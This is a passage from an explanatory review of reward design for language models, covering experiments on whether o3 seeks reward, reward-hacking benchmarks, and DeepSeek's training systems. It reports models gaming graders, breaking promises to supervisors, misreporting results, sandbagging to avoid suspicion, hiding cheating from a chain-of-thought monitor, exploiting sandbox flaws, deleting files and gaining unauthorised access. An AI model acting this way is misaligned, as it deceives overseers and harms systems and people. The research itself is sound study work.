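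If the first copy uses the compact style 90% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 60 points in the grader's favour. The documents have to give two parties opposing preferences because, when early versions described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others shared it, so following the grader looked the same as serving the user. The researchers put the claims in training documents because a model may disbelieve an odd claim in its prompt or recognise it as a test.

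The researchers tested the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. They had trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. But on three other tests, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack coding rewards. After this training, the average gap rose from 33 points to 86 for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

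The main experiment used four checkpoints from an o3 training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during the run, whether the opposing party was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little.

A second set of documents concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then complete its task only by using it. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other version swapped these two goals.

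| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion rather than honesty roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by almost 70. The late checkpoint already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents about completion hardly changed its behaviour. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep the promise. A test about falsifying regulatory reports showed a similar pattern.

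Højmark and colleagues list several limits. The evidence for a rise comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and on two of the four main coding tests the rise was small and uncertain. Fine-tuning may also change more than the intended belief. Future models might detect the change to their beliefs and hide their real preferences. The researchers had to revise the documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably, so a gap of zero on a new model could mean that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed to instill the intended belief.

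In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) described an attempt to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. The attempt, made during a course in AI safety research, did not reproduce the effect.

Several differences could explain this. The largest Olmo 3 has 32 billion parameters, and its RLVR stage followed training on examples and preferences. OpenAI's checkpoints came from a frontier company's production training run. OpenAI also fine-tuned all of o3's parameters, while vigji trained adapters, which are small sets of added parameters. Kimi K2.5's gap of 2 points before its hacking training also suggests that a small gap is not unusual outside OpenAI's models, although documents about OpenAI's leadership may have little relevance to a model from another company.

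The Olmo result is good evidence that RLVR doesn't automatically produce a model that measurably seeks reward. It doesn't show that the o3 trend was an artefact, since models differ in how much they are trained and on what. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements would be more informative than a comparison of two very different runs.

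### Do newer models cheat less?

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, an article for TechRadar on 6 December, covered a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The source appears to be the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched on 1 December. Its reward-hacking test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Faisal and InternetUA give these results:

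| Model | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. This ranking compares companies at one moment, so it can't show a trend by itself. Gray Swan also defines reward hacking broadly. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using, which is closer to carelessness than to gaming a score.

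Earlier tests that year gave worse results. In June, the evaluator METR recorded a higher rate of detected cheating for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated and that most would not admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). If OpenAI's newest model cheats in under 1% of cases, the improvement was fast, but the tests differ too much to compare directly.

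Low rates of reward hacking have been reported before. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models and found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a version of DeepSeek-R1, but later Claude models cheated often in other tests.

An optimistic reading is that developers have improved their rewards. Anthropic describes renewed efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. It also found that adding alignment tasks to reinforcement learning reduced models' tendency to misread evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When its researchers recreated a cybersecurity exercise that had gone wrong, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

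The other reading is that models have learned what graders catch. The best evidence for it is a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, which peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, published on 11 November 2026. The experiment used a task that offers an obvious shortcut, with and without an opening sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour:

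| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The results give some support to both readings. Without the sentence, cheating fell from 57% to 34%, which could reflect better training, although Fable 5.2 may also have guessed more often that it was in a test. Cheating fell further, to 7%, only with the sentence. peralice also found that Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers its solutions used, so convincingly that the grader's correct verdicts of cheating at first looked like errors. Fable 5.2 also exploited a flawed grader in an ordinary benchmark task. These results are tentative because they come from a couple of days' work, and peralice chose the sentence because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier tests.

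Better rewards do not as easily explain an earlier case. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A detector that flagged only implausibly good results would have missed the cheating.

The evidence is therefore good that the newest models from two companies cheat less in ways that tests can detect, but much weaker that they are less inclined to cheat. Measuring that inclination requires either tests that a model can't distinguish from ordinary use or a method, like the contrastive documents, that changes the model's beliefs about its grader.

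### How much this should worry anyone

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human comparisons, is among the most worried. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, November 2026). The concern is that training rewards high scores instead of real help, and models are learning to game the grading.

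Anthropic drew less alarming conclusions from its own worst cases, four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises that had been wrongly connected to the internet. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, coordinated with one another or tried to evade oversight, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The company still calls the incidents serious and supports slowing AI development to give safety research more time.

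These findings are evidence against today's models already working towards a takeover. They are less reassuring about what a more capable model might do to get a high score. Claude Mythos 5 had no goal beyond completing its exercise when it published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed.

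## Late 2026: what surveys cover and what laboratories do

Six surveys of rewards for language models, published between April 2025 and August 2026, differ on what counts as a reward model. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, cover only trained networks, mostly ones that stand in for human preferences. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, uses the term for anything that produces a reward, including fixed rules. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* excludes papers that rely on rules alone, so it covers the method behind R1-Zero mainly for comparison.

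| Survey | Published | Scope | Main open problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | April 2025 | Trained reward models, chiefly for human preferences | Standard tests; overoptimisation; whether rules are enough; judging models that surpass the best experts |
| Wu | May 2025 | All learning from rewards, during training and afterwards | Trained rewards are costly and open to hacking; rules don't carry over to new tasks |
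| *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* | October 2025, later revised | Trained reward models for reasoning | Whether step scores help reinforcement learning; weak generalisation; tests that don't predict usefulness |
| Pan and colleagues | February 2026 (search ended April 2025) | Reward design for reinforcement learning on reasoning | Reward hacking; contaminated benchmarks; how rewards relate to hallucination |
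| Zheng and colleagues | July 2026 | Process reward models | Cost of step labels; transfer between subjects; use with agents; common tests |
| Yang and colleagues | August 2026 | Rewards and training tasks that need less human supervision | Reliable rewards for open-ended and agent tasks; drifting feedback; faulty environments |

A survey's publication date may not show how current it is. Pan and colleagues searched for papers from January 2022 to April 2025. They mention a few later surveys, but the rest of their more than 250 papers predate rubric rewards, the random-reward experiments on Qwen, and DeepSeek's proof verifier. *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, the preprint version of Zheng's survey, first appeared in October 2025 but cites work from as late as February 2026.

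The surveys also differ on whether step scores help reinforcement learning. Zheng and colleagues write that step scores can significantly improve it on reasoning tasks. Zhong and colleagues accept DeepSeek's judgement that the extra computation outweighs the benefit in large training runs. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* treats the question as unresolved. In PAPO, one of the studies it discusses, training on step scores alone collapsed, and multiplying them by the outcome reward brought only small and inconsistent gains. The survey also cites a proof that outcome rewards can be as statistically efficient as step rewards when the data are varied enough. Nobody yet knows whether step scores have fallen short in reinforcement learning for a fundamental reason or because researchers have used them badly.

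It is also unsettled which rewards are easiest to hack. Zheng and colleagues rate outcome reward models as the most resistant because they rely on "ground-truth verification". Such a model learns from verified labels, but in use its score is still a neural network's guess, which is why DeepSeek avoided learned rewards for R1's reasoning tasks. As evidence that step scores are easier to hack, Zheng and colleagues compare lengths in PRM800K, where the standard deviation is 71.7 tokens for steps and 50.6 for whole solutions. But more variable lengths don't show that a policy can exploit a score more easily. It is also odd for whole solutions to vary less than the steps they consist of, unless the second figure is some kind of average.

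### What "preliminary" describes

Pan and colleagues advise readers to treat the conclusions of papers that had not been peer reviewed as "preliminary". These make up a significant share of the papers they cite from late 2024 and early 2025. Zhong and colleagues make the narrower complaint that standard benchmarks for reward models are "nascent". Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A survey of progress in LLM alignment*, call the whole field of reward design "fragmented", from the mathematical form of rewards to how researchers evaluate them.

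The most concrete support for calling reward design "preliminary" concerns how well reward models generalise. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* reports that one reward model was right 72.3% of the time on familiar kinds of prompt and response. Its accuracy fell to 70.3% when the prompts were translated into other languages, and to 65.7% when some words in the responses were replaced with random ones. Random words are an artificial test, but implicit rewards trained with DPO also lost up to 7% of their accuracy under a more ordinary change, when the responses came from a different policy. A process reward model trained on mathematics carried over to physics and chemistry, but did much worse in psychology and history.

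Laboratories are training very capable models while researchers still disagree about which rewards work and why. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (2026), a study of how investors responded to two Chinese model releases, compares Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with the best models available when it came out in mid-2026. On GDPval-AA v2, which tests agents on economically valuable tasks from many occupations, K3 ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On AA-Briefcase, which sets long business projects that end in a spreadsheet, presentation or memo, only Claude Fable 5 did better than K3.

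### DeepSeek-V4 as its own judge

DeepSeek describes its reward systems in more detail than most frontier AI companies. For V4, released in 2026, it first trained specialist models for different subjects and levels of reasoning effort. It trained each one with supervised learning, then with reinforcement learning using GRPO and prompts and rewards chosen for the model's subject.

Rules and test cases supplied the rewards wherever they could check the answer. For everything else, R1 had used conventional reward models that output a single score. V4 dropped these, and DeepSeek instead prepared tasks with rubrics and had a generative reward model judge the responses. The policy itself serves as this reward model, and reinforcement learning trains it both to write responses and to grade them.

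A separate scorer can become outdated, as PRIME's did when its developers froze it. V4's judge changes whenever the policy does, so any improvement in the policy's reasoning can also be used in grading. DeepSeek says the method needs only a small, varied set of human annotations.

The judge may come to share the policy's mistakes or give higher scores to its own style. DeepSeek calls the scoring "highly robust" but gives no measurements in the paragraph describing it. A useful measurement would be how often the judge agreed with outside experts at the start and end of training. Mahmoud and colleagues also found that a policy can exploit what a rubric leaves out even when the judge is accurate. Combining the judge with the policy doesn't add the missing criteria.

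V4's last stage doesn't use rewards at all. Earlier DeepSeek models ended with reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. V4 instead combines more than ten specialists into one student model by on-policy distillation, which minimises

L = w₁ KL(π ‖ π₁) + w₂ KL(π ‖ π₂) + … + w_N KL(π ‖ π_N)

where π is the student, π₁ to π_N are the specialists, and the weights w reflect each specialist's importance. The student writes a response, and training then moves its probabilities for each token towards those of the specialists, mainly the one for that subject.

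A version that needs less computation scores only the token the student wrote, using ln(specialist's probability / student's probability) as the advantage. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the specialist gives it 0.4, the advantage is +0.69. If the specialist gives it 0.05, the advantage is −1.39. DeepSeek considers this version too noisy and often unstable, so it instead compares the two models' probabilities for every token in a vocabulary of more than 100,000.

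The student therefore gets feedback on every token without a process reward model. But rewards still determine what the specialists learn, and a specialist that learned to exploit a flawed reward could pass that behavior on to the student.

### When the environment is the reward

DeepSeek's next report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), focuses more on tasks than on rewards. It introduces no new post-training algorithm. The company credits "essentially all of the observed gains" from post-training to larger, more varied and more easily checked sets of tasks and environments.

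It defines a task as a problem, an environment and a verification system. For example, given a public code repository for a calendar program, one AI agent checks that the program runs in a sealed container and that tests can verify changes to it. The agent then picks a point in the project's history and designs a new feature, such as repeating events. It also specifies some tests that must fail before the change and pass afterwards, and others that must pass both times to catch solutions that break something else.

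A second agent builds the environment and removes anything that would give the solution away. Several other agents attempt the task, and an inspector checks their attempts for errors, tests that don't match the instructions, and ways to cheat. If it finds a problem, a repair agent fixes the task and the inspection starts again. DeepSeek also trains its models to build better tasks, whose tests will produce rewards in later training. It rewards the models for the difficulty and correctness of each task they build.

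Some of the raw material comes from records of real work with the latest model, which employees and outside partners volunteer. DeepSeek keeps complex coding tasks and tasks the model did badly. For office work, it builds imitations of the business software in these records so that the model can retry what it failed at and learn from it.

Yang and colleagues offer a way to place this system. Their ladder has five levels:

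- L0: people judge each response.
- L1: a reusable evaluator applies human standards to new responses.
- L2: rewards no longer depend on human evaluation.
- L3: models also generate the tasks and environments.
- L4: the policy, rewards, tasks and environments all improve together, which Yang and colleagues present as an ideal.

InstructGPT's reward model belongs at L1. DeepSeek's task factory is at least partly at L3, although it still draws on employees' work and public code. The ladder measures how much people still have to supply, and a higher level is not necessarily more reliable. If the agents that build, attempt and inspect a task all miss the same flaw, the flaw will reach training. DeepSeek's description of the inspection gives no estimate of how often this happens.

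DeepSeek acknowledges that agents "frequently" attempted to hack their rewards. Some exploited recently disclosed security flaws in the file system and in AppArmor, a Linux program that restricts what other software may do. Others obtained answers from the servers that supply software packages. Agents also deleted essential system files, sometimes the whole file system. DeepSeek tightened the restrictions on each environment and treats a crash caused by the agent as a failed attempt. These exploits go well beyond a policy finding a phrase that its judge scores highly, because the agent attacks the machine that runs the check.

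V4.1-Flash also learns how long to think. Each prompt states an effort level from 1 to 100, and training compares a response only with others at the same level. Suppose 2 of 8 low-effort responses are correct and 6 of 8 high-effort ones are. If the advantage is the reward minus the group's average, a correct low-effort response gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and a correct high-effort one gets 1 − 0.75 = +0.25. If all 16 were in one group, both would get +0.5. Separate groups therefore give more credit for solving the problem quickly when that is hard to do.

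DeepSeek's claim that data and environments explain the gains is plausible, and its charts show coding scores still rising as reinforcement learning continues. But V4.1-Flash also has a new architecture and a new base model, pretrained on 45 trillion tokens, so comparing it with its predecessor can't separate the effect of better tasks from that of a better starting point. Separating them would require training the same base model on the old tasks and on the new ones.

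### What other laboratories disclose

Moonshot AI described a policy that judges its own responses earlier than DeepSeek-V4 did. *Kimi K2* (July 2025) combines RLVR with a "self-critique rubric reward", so the model learns from its own evaluations as well as from tasks with outside checks. K2 has 1 trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them for each token, and was trained with reinforcement learning in both real and synthetic environments.

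*Kimi K2.5* (2026) extended this training to text and images together and added a system in which the model divides a task among several agents working in parallel. This makes credit assignment harder, because a good final result doesn't show which agent deserves the reward. Kimi's launch announcement for the 2.8-trillion-parameter K3 gave benchmark results and left further training details to a later technical report.

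Public weights let anyone run a model and examine its behaviour, but they don't include the tasks or graders used to train it. The Allen Institute for AI published Olmo 3's training data and code as well as its checkpoints, so an outsider could test the model for reward seeking, whereas the same test on o3 needed OpenAI's cooperation.

OpenAI used to disclose many details of its training. For InstructGPT, it reported the number of contractors, the number of prompts and the size of the reward model, and in 2023 it released the 800,000 step labels of PRM800K. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published comparable accounts of their current models, so outsiders don't know which graders the companies use, how they weight them, what tasks they train on or how long the training lasts.

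Much of what OpenAI and Anthropic still publish about rewards, including the o3 experiments on reward seeking and Anthropic's work on reward hacking, concerns failures. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* discusses another example, in which OpenAI researchers used a simpler model to check a policy's chain of thought for signs of cheating and made the result part of the reward. The policy could learn to hide its reward hacking instead of stopping. Google's researchers have published methods such as OmegaPRM and tested them on Gemini, but successful tests don't show whether Google used the methods to train a released model.

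Commercial competition is the most likely reason for this secrecy, but there may also be a technical one. Højmark's group changed o3's behaviour by training it on documents about what its grader rewarded. If a company published a full description of its graders, the description could end up in the training data of its next model and affect that model's behaviour too.

### Why published experiments are smaller

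Most experiments with new rewards use small models and short runs. The *Autorubric* entry below comes from *Autorubric* (2026), which demonstrates a general system for scoring with rubrics. The other runs appeared earlier in this history of the field:

| Training run | Size of policy (parameters) | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| *Autorubric* | 4 billion | 50 |
| PRIME | 7 billion | 240 |
| Rubric Dropout | 8 billion | 600 |
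| ProRL | 1.5 billion | More than 2,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 671 billion | 10,400 |

The number of responses gives a clearer comparison than the number of steps, because each run generates a different number of responses per step. *Autorubric* trained on about 320 prompts with eight responses to each, and went through them five times, for a total of about 12,800 responses. R1-Zero's run, in 2024 or the first days of 2025, produced about 5.3 million, more than 400 times as many.

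In the smaller run, the number of validation responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, and responses became a third shorter. But the best checkpoint came at step 25, and the average training score began to fall after the third pass through the data. A run of this length can show that a reward works at first, but not how a policy would behave after several million attempts. Many of the worst failures of rubric rewards and step scores appeared only after hundreds of steps.

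Published reward models have also tended to score short texts. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) trained 8-billion-parameter scorers on four H100 processors with a limit of 512 tokens, which was sensible for GSM8K and MATH solutions. On the 2025 AIME, responses from R1-0528, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged about 45 times that limit.

For agents, the environments may be a bigger obstacle than the model. Training V4.1-Flash required millions of sandboxes, the isolated computers in which agents work, running at the same time. DeepSeek fits more than 2,500 on one machine, so each million takes up to 400 machines, plus the processors that run and train the model. Evaluation also costs money. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* reports that running the Intelligence Index, a set of benchmarks, on Kimi K3 cost $2,437. A university group could afford that once, but not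 for every checkpoint of every run.

Smaller groups also struggle to update a learned reward as the policy improves. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains models that read images, checking each criterion with a program where possible and with a judge model otherwise. On average, this beat plain RLVR on three public training datasets. But the frontier models that wrote the rubrics didn't improve along with the policy, so the paper names rubric quality as a possible bottleneck. DeepSeek can retrain its own judge in every run, but a group that relies on another company's model can't update the model that writes its rubrics.

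### Does research lead or follow?

DeepSeek's own account is the best evidence that laboratories do not have secret reward methods far ahead of published work. V4.1-Flash matches the closed frontier models on several standard agent benchmarks, though not on agent tasks that need expert scientific knowledge, and the company says it used well-established training methods to get there. GRPO appeared in a 2024 paper, and DeepSeek credits on-policy distillation to work that other groups published in 2024 and 2025. In April 2025, the DeepSeek-GRM paper left reinforcement learning with its judge to future work, and DeepSeek then used a judge of the same general kind to train policies for V4.

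In these cases research came first, but it was often the laboratory's own. DeepSeek developed both GRPO and DeepSeek-GRM, and OpenAI and Google had produced much of the early work on verifiers and step scores. It is hard to say who led on rubrics, because *Kimi K2* described its rubric reward in the same month that Scale AI's researchers published *Rubrics as Rewards*.

Practice has also changed since some of the surveys were written. In April 2025, Zhong and colleagues described a growing trend towards combining rules with learned scores, citing DeepSeek's models among others. About a year later, DeepSeek had abandoned conventional learned scores. The survey left open whether rule-based rewards are enough for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek has in effect answered that they are enough where an answer is easy to check, and that a model has to judge elsewhere.

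The larger gap is therefore in tasks and environments, and in knowing which published methods still work at full scale. Laboratories can test a method on a frontier model, but they rarely publish failures. One useful exception is DeepSeek's report that it tried and dropped step scores and tree search for R1, though it gave no measurements. Without more such reports, other researchers can't tell whether a laboratory ignored their method, tried it and found it useless, or is using it now.
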